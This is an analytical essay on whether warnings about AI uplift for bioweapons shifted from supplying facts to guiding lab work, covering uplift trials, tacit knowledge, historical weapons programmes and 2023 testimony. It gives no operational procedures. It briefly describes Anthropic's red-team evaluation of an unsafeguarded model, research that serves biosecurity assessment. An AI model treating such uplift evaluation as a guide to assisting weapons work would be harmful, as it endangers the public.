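# How claims of AI bioweapons uplift shifted from providing facts to guiding laboratory work

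## What AI uplift means and why laboratory skill matters

In debates about biological weapons, "AI uplift" means how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the internet alone. Concern grew quickly after chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) came into general use in late 2022. In 2023, the warnings were mainly that a chatbot might give an untrained person facts, or the outline of an attack plan, that they would otherwise struggle to assemble. By 2025 and 2026, the warnings were mainly about practical work, such as rescuing a failed experiment, supplying know-how that textbooks leave out, interpreting a photograph or operating equipment. Whether that change was reasonable depends partly on what "uplift" means and partly on an argument about laboratory skill that long predates chatbots.

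### Uplift is a comparison

The words "than with the internet alone" matter because so much biology is already public. Someone who gets a fact from a chatbot in ten seconds instead of from a search engine in two minutes has mostly just saved a little time.

An invented example shows why a model's own test score does not measure uplift. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 90 of 100 written questions about some harmless laboratory procedure. Researchers recruit 200 people and split them at random into two groups of 100. One group has the internet, the other has the internet and the chatbot, and everybody tries to carry out the procedure. With the internet alone 60 people succeed; with the chatbot 62 do. The uplift is two percentage points. The researchers then repeat the exercise with new volunteers and a harder procedure, on which the chatbot again answers 90 questions out of 100. This time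 5 people succeed with the internet alone and 20 with the chatbot, an uplift of 15 points. (One could also say "four times as many", which is equally true and sounds more alarming.)

The chatbot scored 90% both times. That score doesn't measure how much people could have found without the chatbot, or whether they ask it the right question, notice a bad answer, and have the manual skill to do what the good answers describe. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction between benchmarks, which grade a model's outputs on a fixed set of questions, and trials, which randomly assign people to have AI or not and measure the effect on their performance.

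Not everyone uses the word so strictly. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK government's AI Safety Institute uses "uplift studies" only for studies of how AI might help bad actors cause real-world harm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used the term for differences between one version of a model and the next, a comparison that involves no human participants. Two organisations can therefore both report "uplift" even though their results aren't comparable.

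The internet-only group is also getting harder to arrange. Search engines now build AI into their results, so a volunteer in that group may receive AI help without looking for it, which would make the measured uplift too small. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests, that some researchers therefore limit the group to something like the online resources of 2023. They also note that bonuses for doing well give volunteers a reason to cheat.

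The choice of task matters too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) points out that if most people can finish a task with the internet alone, an experiment using that task cannot find uplift even where it is occurring. If 98 of the 100 internet users in the example had succeeded, a chatbot could have raised the success rate by at most two percentage points.

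Trials can also be too small to detect a real effect. With the harder procedure's success rates of 5% and 20% but only 20 people in each group, one person would succeed with the internet and four with the chatbot. If the chatbot were useless, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in three. (With 100 people in each group, it would do so less than one time in a hundred.) The small trial would therefore end in a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference. That wouldn't show that the chatbot made no difference, and in this invented case it quadrupled the success rate.

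A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle liquids, cells and other physical material rather than work on a computer. A novice is a person with little or no hands-on laboratory training, which can include someone with a doctorate in physics, though each study sets its own threshold. Romero-Severson and colleagues, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, distinguish knowledge-based uplift from what they call "real uplift", an increase in what an unskilled person can do in a working laboratory. They observe that most studies had asked people for hypothetical scenarios or written protocols (step-by-step instructions for a procedure), and that there is a large gap between producing these and carrying out the work.

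### Four kinds of help

An AI system can help with practical work more or less directly, as baking bread illustrates.

The help an AI system can give a baker starts with facts, such as what yeast feeds on and what temperature kills it, which a good encyclopedia also supplies. Planning comes next. The system helps the baker choose a recipe that suits the oven, list what to buy and put the stages in a workable order. This replaces the help of someone who has organised such a job before.

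AI can also give step-by-step instructions and help with troubleshooting, which means working out why an attempt failed and what to change. If a loaf comes out flat, there are half a dozen possible reasons. An experienced baker in the kitchen would ask two questions, press the crumb and name the most likely one. A chatbot has only what the novice tells it, unless it is multimodal, meaning it takes in images, sound or video as well as text. Then it can at least use a photo of the loaf.

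Agents are the AI systems closest to the work. They can carry out a chain of steps with software tools or equipment, as well as answer questions. An agent might order the flour, set the machine, and adjust the next batch after measuring the last. If it also controlled a capable robot, the baker would have little left to do.

This order reflects how close each kind of help is to the practical work, not when AI systems will be able to provide it. A system that succeeds at one kind may still fail at another. For example, it may write an excellent baking plan but be unable to help with a flat loaf. Even strong evidence about facts and plans therefore can't establish whether a system can troubleshoot, and a written answer about troubleshooting still leaves open whether the next loaf will rise.

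### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Instructions alone often fail because much practical knowledge is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down or that nobody has written it down. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". It describes three kinds of tacit knowledge, following a classification that the sociologist Harry Collins devised and that *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (Revill and Jefferson, 2014) applied to weapons programmes.

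Weak tacit knowledge is know-how that could be put into words but hasn't been, because the person who has it can't explain it, doesn't want to, or never thought it worth the trouble. *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay by Abi Olvera on AI and biological risk, gives the example of a grandmother who knows exactly how much a "pinch" is. Her knowledge is weakly tacit because a kitchen scale could turn much of it into a number.

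Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a description, and the laboratory equivalent is the pipette, a precise dropper for moving small amounts of liquid. Jefferson and colleagues relay the experience of a group of amateur biologists in Manchester, who found that the hardest part of one of their projects was handling the pipette; the better practised among them said the technique had taken weeks to acquire. (People who have done such work disagree about how much practice it really needs.)

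Communal tacit knowledge exists only in a group. A restaurant kitchen, for example, depends on cooks who each know their own station and anticipate one another, and no single cook could write down how the whole kitchen works. Something similar happens in iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer biological systems. Jefferson and colleagues cite a study of one team whose members drifted into separate specialities as the deadline approached. One student had hoped to combine modelling with some laboratory experience, but gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics.

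A system that works in text is best suited to supplying the weak kind. It can describe a bodily skill without conferring it, and it may or may not be able to substitute for a team. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) had already applied this division to language models. A single task can also involve more than one kind, so someone whose experiment fails may be unable to tell whether they lacked an unwritten tip or a steady hand.

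### The argument before chatbots

Historians and sociologists had been using these distinctions for years to explain why biological weapons programmes so often disappointed their funders. The fullest account is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which argues that such programmes are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what the investment would suggest. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, explains that she compared five cases: the large American and Soviet programmes, the smaller covert ones of Iraq and South Africa, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Her evidence included interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. She concluded that written documents record knowledge incompletely, because users adapt common protocols and seldom write down what they changed.

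The Soviet case is the most telling because the recipients had nearly everything a novice lacks. In a later essay, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes two weapons that one institute designed for other facilities to produce. The facilities received detailed protocols and samples, but their staff could not make the weapons until the original designers came to help. One of the weapons took five years to get into production at a plant in Kazakhstan. Part of the delay came from missing know-how, which a visiting team supplied by working alongside the local staff. Much of the rest came from adapting the protocol to the new site's equipment and people.

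The Soviet Union did eventually produce biological weapons in very large quantities, as Eden and colleagues also record. Missing know-how delayed a state that could send its experts by train, and kept the work expensive, but did not stop it. Most writers turn to Aum Shinrikyo to consider whether a lack of know-how would stop a small group altogether.

The cult had about a billion dollars, by the estimate Olvera gives, and members trained in medicine, engineering and microbiology, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) cites a study by Richard Danzig and colleagues, who suggested that the difference between book knowledge and hands-on knowledge might help explain why. Danzig and colleagues thought biological weapons required more hands-on knowledge than chemical ones, for which a trained chemist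 might manage with the documents. According to Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the cult lost know-how when it moved its operations to another site for security. However, the cult is a single case, and it made many mistakes at once. A reader who had worked with DNA replied to Olvera that the cult was freakishly incompetent and that a more methodical group might not repeat its errors, a possibility that one case cannot rule out.

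Other scholars expected the barrier to fall. Tucker (2011), in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, describes a school of thought which held that biology was undergoing "de-skilling": as companies automated methods and sold them as kits, each method would need less tacit knowledge, until people with only basic training could use it. This had already happened to some standard techniques, which undergraduates and even advanced high school students could perform, but the harder stages had not become de-skilled. Tucker also recalls that between the 1920s and the 1950s, promoters of new plant-breeding methods promised that amateur gardeners would soon be using them. New roses and orchids appeared, but amateurs never adopted the methods. Both schools therefore had evidence, but it concerned different tasks. Revill and Jefferson found that information technology had partly eroded some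 aspects of tacit knowledge. Since 2006, for instance, one scientific journal has published films of experiments to show details that a written protocol misses.

Official warnings of that period paid little attention to any of this. Marris and colleagues reviewed the literature on synthetic biology and biosecurity since 1999 and named six influential reports, from bodies in the United States and Europe, that never used the term "tacit knowledge". Policy discussion focused on who could get materials and published information. The 2023 warnings about chatbots followed many earlier warnings about access to information, and critics could already respond that information was never the hard part of making a bioweapon.

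AI companies and researchers later began to stress troubleshooting and unwritten know-how, which their critics had already emphasized. They may have been refining their earlier claims, spelling out what they had meant from the start as models improved and better tests became possible. Or they may have been replacing those claims because they had held up poorly when people tested them.

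## Three answers: sharper forecasts, moved goalposts, or an unchanged barrier

The warnings clearly changed emphasis, but people disagree about why. Those most worried about AI tend to say their forecasts became sharper as models improved. Some critics suspect that the warners changed the claim because the original had held up poorly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and others who study past weapons programmes think the obstacles that held those programmes back remain, whichever kind of help people now warn about. Someone can hold parts of more than one view, for instance by thinking that laboratory help was always the real worry but that companies spoke about it too confidently.

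### Sharper forecasts

Some claims made in 2023 already went beyond providing facts, which supports the case for continuity. That year Sandbrink listed help in the laboratory, including help when experiments fail, among the ways language models might matter. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, told the United States Congress the same year that some steps depended on knowledge that neither Google nor textbooks supplied. Both passages appear in a hostile source, *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. Sandbrink, however, called it an open question how much tacit knowledge matters in biological research.

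Policy papers also made claims about future models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some models would be too dangerous to open-source, meaning to publish so that anyone can copy, run and alter them. Its stated focus was "forthcoming models". If the claim was about those models, an experiment with the chatbots of 2023 could show whether the danger already existed, but not whether later models would create it.

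METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by a researcher on a later laboratory trial, dates the improvement in models to early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that this result changed the minds of people who had expected such ability to be years away. He thought it disproved the idea that the tacit-knowledge barrier could never fall, although he accepted that a written test cannot cover physical skills such as holding a pipette.

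*How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses events from the same months to explain why a sceptical review soon seemed outdated. The review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), concluded in December that current language models posed no immediate risk. By the following April, OpenAI was describing its models as approaching "high" risk, and in May Anthropic activated stricter safeguards. These were the developers' judgements of their own products, so they are better evidence that the developers had become worried than that the worry was justified.

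Jasper Götting works at SecureBio, the non-profit that produced the virology questions. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he offered an explanation of how a system trained largely on text could know things nobody has written down. He suggested that people may call this knowledge tacit because no human can hold so many scattered pieces of information in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas a language model can. If he is right, some of what looked like practical skill was knowledge of a very large number of small facts.

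The last part of the case is that the later claim can be shown to be wrong. "Chatbots will make biological weapons easier to build" is hard to test. The METR author asked whether a novice could use AI to do wet-lab tasks that they could not otherwise do, and a non-profit called Active Site tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the outcome. The trial produced a null result on its main measure. That counted against the forecast, but people who hold this view can fairly say that their forecast was testable.

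### Moved goalposts

The accusation of moved goalposts is pieced together here from points made by named critics. None of them puts it in those words, and 1a3orn wrote before the results of the planning studies were published.

1a3orn's essay traces every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* to its source. Its "Principle of Substitution" requires evidence that a model gives people information they can't easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. Its "Blocker Principle" requires evidence that lacking this information is what stops people. If knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty, a perfect chatbot removes only that 0.1%. By these standards, the citations provided very little evidence. They led to Anthropic statements based on unpublished data and to an experiment with no internet-only group. Apart from the unpublished data, 1a3orn found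 nothing in the chain of research that could have led anyone to conclude that open models were safe.

Readers objected that the policy paper was about future models, and one pointed to a footnote in which its authors said they did not claim that existing models were already too risky. In the discussion beneath *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to this, but replied that the paper made different claims at different times, describing models that might be indefinitely far off while recommending policies to start soon or now. That was the closest anyone came in 2023 to saying that the goalposts had moved. When another reader said that nobody serious was worried about current systems, someone replied that a researcher in the field had apparently said that same week that an already released model had harmed everyone on Earth.

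A SecureBio employee objected that some of the evidence might be too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn accepted this but thought researchers should therefore be more open about everything else, by saying what would count as evidence against their claims and paying trusted opponents to check their reasoning.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made a similar demand more formally in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. To establish it, an analyst should identify the threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend itself, and state the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this scheme to seven studies of various kinds of misuse and judged six of them incomplete.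 They found no evidence of marginal risk in the biosecurity study. In a footnote, they added that two recent planning studies had found no significant gain over the internet, and that access to information might not be a major barrier. They also wrote that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, though it doesn't establish on its own that the risk has grown.

An updated version of the moved-goalposts charge starts in 2023, when the public heard mostly about information and plans. Early in 2024, studies of planning found little uplift. The warnings then turned to laboratory help, which takes a laboratory, a large group of volunteers and a couple of months to test. The policy conclusions stayed roughly the same. If people shift the claim to something untested after each disappointing result, no result can count against it.

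Critics found another example after the bench trial. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the trial had tested the wrong people. It said experts should benefit first because they know what to ask and can judge the answers, and that the danger will be well advanced by the time novices benefit. A reader replied with a rough calculation. If one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale, that makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. The post's author answered that there had been some dangerous experts in the past and that each attempt by an expert would be expected to do much more damage. That may be true, but a warning about experts concerns a population some 1,500 times smaller than a warning about everybody, and anyone who switches between them should say how the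 total risk has changed.

Some evidence also suggests that precautions no longer depend on finding uplift. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards because the tests are inconclusive and the risk remains plausible. According to Transformer, the companies now emphasize their uncertainty and are much more open than a year earlier to the possibility that their models are dangerous. Being unable to rule out a danger is a reasonable argument for caution when the possible harm is enormous, but it is a weaker claim than having found one. People who hear only about the safeguards may not notice the difference.

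One weakness of this charge is that the critics had asked for something like this change. The Blocker Principle called for those warning about AI to show that it helps with whatever actually stops people from making bioweapons. Anyone who took that seriously would have stopped counting facts and started looking at laboratory work, even though it is much harder to study.

### An unchanged barrier

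Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has often heard that biological weapons are about to become easy to make. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she traces the idea to American intelligence statements of the mid-1980s, which said that anyone with the material, the technology and the scientific information could make one. She thinks analysts borrowed this from nuclear weapons, where scarce material really is a major obstacle. The American biological weapons programme ended in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s, so few practitioners are left to correct them. She once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said of course they could. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else they would need to know. By the end he had decided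 that it wasn't so simple, and American veterans did the same.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* she applies this experience to AI. Suppose a chatbot writes a novice an excellent protocol. Like the protocols that the Soviet designers sent out, it leaves out unwritten know-how and does not allow for local conditions. The attempt fails, so the novice asks the chatbot why, but judging its diagnosis takes expertise that the novice lacks. Even a flawless written answer does not give the novice skill. An expert can judge the answer better but still has to try it at the bench. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore accepts that AI may help experts solve problems, but denies that it lets novices skip the learning.

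She also thinks analysts have made the problem look easier by treating tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that a better tool could write down. Such tips are only the weak kind of tacit knowledge. People also pick up habits from working beside a colleague for a long time, often without either of them noticing, and teams hold knowledge communally. A lone user would lack both, even with a perfect adviser. She also criticizes most assessments for examining only an early stage of the work, although later stages require different skills and somebody has to make all the stages fit together.

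She told Hear This Idea that accomplished virologists at a new Soviet institute needed about five years to learn weapons work, with experienced weapons scientists to train them. She also reports that veterans of the American programme, which began without such teachers, estimated that their own learning took about two decades. But these states wanted reliable military weapons, and a small group might settle for something much cruder.

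Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* supports the same conclusion with arithmetic. If a project has seven steps that must all succeed, and each has a 50% chance, the whole project has about a 0.8% chance. Help with planning barely changes this, because even if AI made one step certain, the chance would only double to about 1.6%.

If AI instead helps a little with every step, raising the odds of each from 50% to 70%, the project succeeds about 8% of the time, a tenfold increase. Olvera's figure also allows only one attempt at each step. With two attempts at 50% odds, each step succeeds 75% of the time and the whole project about 13%. A person who can work out what went wrong should do better on the second attempt, so the project's chances depend a good deal on whether AI can help a novice troubleshoot.

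SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak, writing with four colleagues, dispute the barrier itself in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object to putting every kind of skill under one name, and instead arrange skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, following a protocol in order takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They agree that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they think misuse may not require it. To show that ordinary skills are within reach, they cite the 131,500 biology and biomedicine degrees awarded by American institutions in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM each year. Nearly all of those people had teachers and a laboratory, though, so the figures are better evidence that beginners can learn with help than that they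 can learn alone.

Brent and McKelvey go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), arguing that language models can put into words what makes a technical project succeed, and that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a position in between, treating a bare list of instructions as unlikely to be enough but raising the question of what more interactive teaching might change. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is probably most open to challenge on this point. She says that personal skill passes between people who work side by side for a long time, and nobody yet knows how much of that a system that watches and corrects could replace.

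Lack of skill may not be the main thing preventing attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet attacks remain very rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people.

### Did the sceptics move too?

People who defend the warnings say that sceptics have also changed their argument, and should answer for it if the warners must. According to Transformer, early sceptics argued that chatbots could not give bad actors anything a search engine didn't already offer. The more familiar argument now is that novices lack hands-on skill.

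The argument that AI only provides what people could find on Google has weakened. The virologists who took SecureBio's test could use the internet, and o3 still beat nearly all of them, so a quick search was not enough to answer the questions. This result should have surprised anyone who relied entirely on that argument.

But many sceptics had never relied on it alone. 1a3orn set out both principles in the same essay in 2023. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* with a degree in molecular biology wrote that most of the barriers were practical. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book had come out in 2014. The countercharge therefore fits the sceptical side as a whole, whose most popular argument changed, better than it fits these people. The warners are in a similar position, since Sandbrink had mentioned troubleshooting in 2023, when most headlines were about information.

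The two sides also accuse each other of changing what "tacit knowledge" means, and each accusation could be true of some people. Wiblin included both debugging failed experiments and hand movements when putting the old objection to Moulange. After the virology test, a sceptic could drop debugging from the definition without saying so and keep only the hand movements. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts on the other side narrowed the term by keeping the part that fits into a written question and forgetting the rest.

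### Four tests for a revised claim

People should revise their claims when new evidence comes in, so a revision alone doesn't show whether they made a forecast sharper or only protected it from being proved wrong. Four tests help to tell these apart.

A prediction counts for more if it was made before the null result, when its author could not have known the answer. An early statement counts only for the person or organisation that made it, and a passing mention counts for less than a main argument. It also matters which null result the prediction came before. In January 2026, about a month before Active Site's results came out, Moulange told Wiblin that trained people gain more from AI than novices do. But he already knew by then that most studies of novices had found little uplift.

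One test of whether a claim has become sharper is whether it rules out more outcomes. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* reports that the median forecaster expected 12% of novices to finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. An experiment could contradict that forecast, and this one did. No experiment could contradict the claim that AI could help someone, someday. The policy paper's footnote also ruled out nothing, since it neither claimed that existing models were too risky nor predicted how risky the next generation would be. The argument about experts could pass this test, because the post proposes an experiment. Each expert would do one task with the internet alone and a matched task with AI, half of them in the opposite order, so that researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The post says that a 40% saving in time would be informative,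 but it doesn't say what result would show that its author was wrong.

**Did its holders lower their confidence?** A null result should usually lower confidence without eliminating it, and how much depends on the study. As an invented example, suppose someone is 70% sure that AI gives novices substantial help. A small trial would miss such help 40% of the time, and would find no effect 95% of the time if there were no help. By Bayes' rule, a null result should leave that person about 50% sure. If a larger trial would instead miss the help only 10% of the time, they should fall to about 20%. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters whether and how the results had changed their views of biological risk, which is the kind of evidence needed here. Support for safeguards is a poor substitute, since a person can become less certain of a catastrophe and still want protection from it.

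Sceptics should also say in advance what would change their minds, and they are wrong to treat a null result as proof that AI doesn't help, particularly if the trial was small. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley partly meets this standard by asking researchers to observe what scientists can actually do with AI, what difficulties they meet and how they solve them. She does not name a result that would persuade her that the barrier had fallen. A trial in which novices with AI clearly outperformed novices without it would be an obvious candidate, although she could reply, consistently with what she has written, that a few tasks in a well-equipped laboratory are still a long way from a weapon.

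## What the warnings of 2023 said

Several people said in 2023 that AI could help with laboratory work. Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, and Amodei of Anthropic both described it helping people troubleshoot laboratory work. These claims could not have been a response to the controlled studies that found little uplift in planning, because those came out early in 2024. Two experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supplied most of the published evidence, but they tested whether chatbots would give people information and help them plan.

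### Deadlier weapons

The earliest of these warnings came from Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, who had previously worked on technology and national security in the White House. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he told a Senate committee on 8 March that the United States was unprepared for several uses of AI, including "the design of advanced biological weapons". The last of his eight recommendations was to spend more on biodefence, because AI might help people design pathogens much more destructive than natural ones. He didn't mention chatbots, untrained users or laboratory help, and he didn't say when AI might make this possible.

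He returned to the subject on 19 April before another Senate committee. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) said that the use of AI to develop new weapons, including biological ones, against which there were no reliable defences kept him up at night. He thought the model used would most likely be one stolen from the United States or built with American technology. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) quotes him as saying that "some of these large models" could be applied to "very capable biological weapons".

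Sandbrink distinguishes language models, which might let more people do what experts can already do, from biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and might let experts do something worse. Matheny was mostly worried about the design tools. His testimony therefore doesn't support either side in the argument about novices, although Amodei cited it in July as raising "some similar concerns".

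### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes a class exercise at MIT in which participants tried to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. ("Dual-use" describes knowledge that people can use for good or for harm.) Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four, and those with graduate training in science sat out. Each group questioned GPT-4 and other chatbots on one computer, and its members could use search engines on their own devices. After an hour, each group reported what it had learned, and the study used these reports as its data.

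No group worked with the internet alone, so the exercise can't measure uplift. The students had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics earlier in the course, so they began with knowledge that most novices wouldn't have. Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this, calling their work "a qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records.

Soice and colleagues describe the chatbots' help with laboratory work differently in different parts of their paper. In the abstract, they write that the chatbots identified detailed protocols "and how to troubleshoot them". In the results section, they describe the chatbots suggesting pathogens, pointing to published methods and discussing how people obtain what those methods require, but they give no example of troubleshooting. They later acknowledge that the hour was too short for a chatbot to guide anyone through a procedure. They add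 that "there is little need" for such guidance because the published instructions are so detailed, though chatbots are good at giving context and acting as a sounding board.

One of the groups may have asked in general terms what to do if a protocol failed. But nobody had tried a protocol, so there was no failure to diagnose, and the abstract's four words on troubleshooting are weak evidence of an early prediction. The remark about "little need" is evidence against one, because it assumes that good written instructions are nearly enough, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes in a history of Soviet production plants.

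Soice and colleagues recognised that the laboratory work was beyond the students. They worried that someone without the skill might get other people to do the work, so their concern didn't depend on a chatbot teaching it. One remedy they proposed was to leave less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research, out of the training data, which they estimated would eliminate nearly all of the risk. This suggests they thought the main danger was access to published information. Leaving out so few papers would probably do less to limit a chatbot's ability to work out why an experiment had failed, which might draw on any part of biology.

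Their conclusion was much stronger than the exercise could support. They wrote that once scientists had credibly identified agents that could cause a pandemic, language models would make these "widely accessible", even to novices, but they gave no date. They accepted that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, but attributed this mainly to scientists' limited knowledge of which pathogens could cause one.

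### Sandbrink's four kinds of help

Sandbrink published his paper the same month and was more cautious about the exercise, pointing out that it had no comparison group. His own contribution was to classify four ways language models might help someone misuse biology.

1. **Teaching.** A chatbot can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and mention something the beginner didn't know to ask about. Sandbrink left open whether the chatbots of the time taught such subjects better than a search engine did.
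2. **Planning.** A model can suggest ways of obtaining, changing or spreading a biological agent. This is the kind of help that Soice and colleagues had looked for.
3. **Laboratory instructions and troubleshooting.** A model might become a laboratory assistant, and Sandbrink thought multimodal models would be particularly important here.
4. **Autonomous science.** Later systems might break a project into parts, use specialised software and direct laboratory robots, so that a small group could do what used to take a large team.

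Sandbrink illustrated the third with Aum Shinrikyo. The cult's lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and the relevant protocols, yet failed at an important laboratory step. Sandbrink suggested that he might have succeeded with an assistant to give him tailored instructions and help him troubleshoot. Nobody can test that claim, but it is about practical work. It also concerns a trained scientist, so little follows from it about what the same assistant could do for a novice.

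Sandbrink then asked which sorts of tacit knowledge an assistant could replace. He expected bodily skill to remain "largely untouched"; only capable robots would remove the need for it. The weak kind might become easier to get, and so might the communal kind, because a model can draw on many specialities at once. If he was right, models should improve at written troubleshooting well before they make much difference to tasks that depend on manual skill. That prediction was fairly specific for 2023, and later experiments could contradict it.

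He also described a risk that doesn't require any uplift. If AI assistants make laboratory work look easier, more people may attempt it, which raises the chance that someone succeeds.

Sandbrink revised the paper later in 2023, and the revised text cites an American presidential order from that October. Science|Business, a European news service on research policy, described the laboratory argument before the British government's AI safety summit in November, so the paper already contained it by the autumn. He called the risks "largely speculative" and did not say when any of the four might arise. He gave examples from past weapons programmes but reported no experiment of his own.

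### Amodei's forecast and its deadline

On 25 July, Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in using biology to cause harm required knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks" and specialised expertise. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could fill in such steps, and found that it could fill in some, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards, which would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

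Amodei didn't explain what kind of knowledge was missing until two weeks after the testimony, in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he complained that various people had misunderstood him. He said models could already say frightening things about biology, but often these were things anyone could Google, and they didn't particularly worry him. He thought such demonstrations made the real danger harder to see. The missing pieces were "kind of implicit knowledge", such as what to change when a laboratory protocol goes wrong, and were scattered across many textbooks or absent from all of them. He said the models mostly couldn't supply them. Sometimes they could, and sometimes they made things up, which he called "the thing that's keeping us safe".

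Amodei's statement is the best evidence that, at least in his case, the later emphasis on troubleshooting was not a retreat. He made it publicly, as his main point, months before the results of the planning studies came out. He also rejected the idea that a chatbot is dangerous because it repeats what is on the internet, which is the claim those studies would later weaken.

Knowing what to change after a failure is mostly weak tacit knowledge. Amodei argued that if AI supplied it, many more people could carry out an attack, but his testimony doesn't provide the evidence that 1a3orn's Blocker Principle requires for that inference.

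Outsiders also couldn't examine the evidence, because Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive. The day after the hearing, its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) gave a general account. (Red teaming means trying to make a system do harm in order to find its weaknesses.) Experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning a model without the monitoring that protects the public version. They found that it sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most of the areas they studied, and that larger models did better.

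Anthropic concluded from this that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It judged both effects "likely small today". But it still wanted to run experiments comparing models, including multimodal and tool-using ones, with a search engine. Its claim about uplift was therefore the judgement of experts who had seen the model's answers but had not measured what novices could do with them.

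The forecast rested on two trends. In his testimony, Amodei roughly measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training methods. He said that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that speed was doubling every one to two years, and that the methods were becoming about twice as effective each year. Together these figures imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. But they describe what goes into a model, and Amodei gave no formula in the testimony for converting that growth into a number of laboratory problems solved. For that he relied on the second trend, which came from Anthropic's private comparison of newer models with older ones. He also told the podcast that he had often seen models go from barely managing a task to doing it well,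 as when GPT-3 learned arithmetic.

Amodei's confidence varied with the setting. In his opening statement at the hearing, reproduced in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he repeated the forecast without the condition about safeguards. Later in the hearing, answering a question, he described the biological risks as "likely to come in two to three years". On the podcast he said there was a substantial risk but it wasn't certain: "It could be 50-50."

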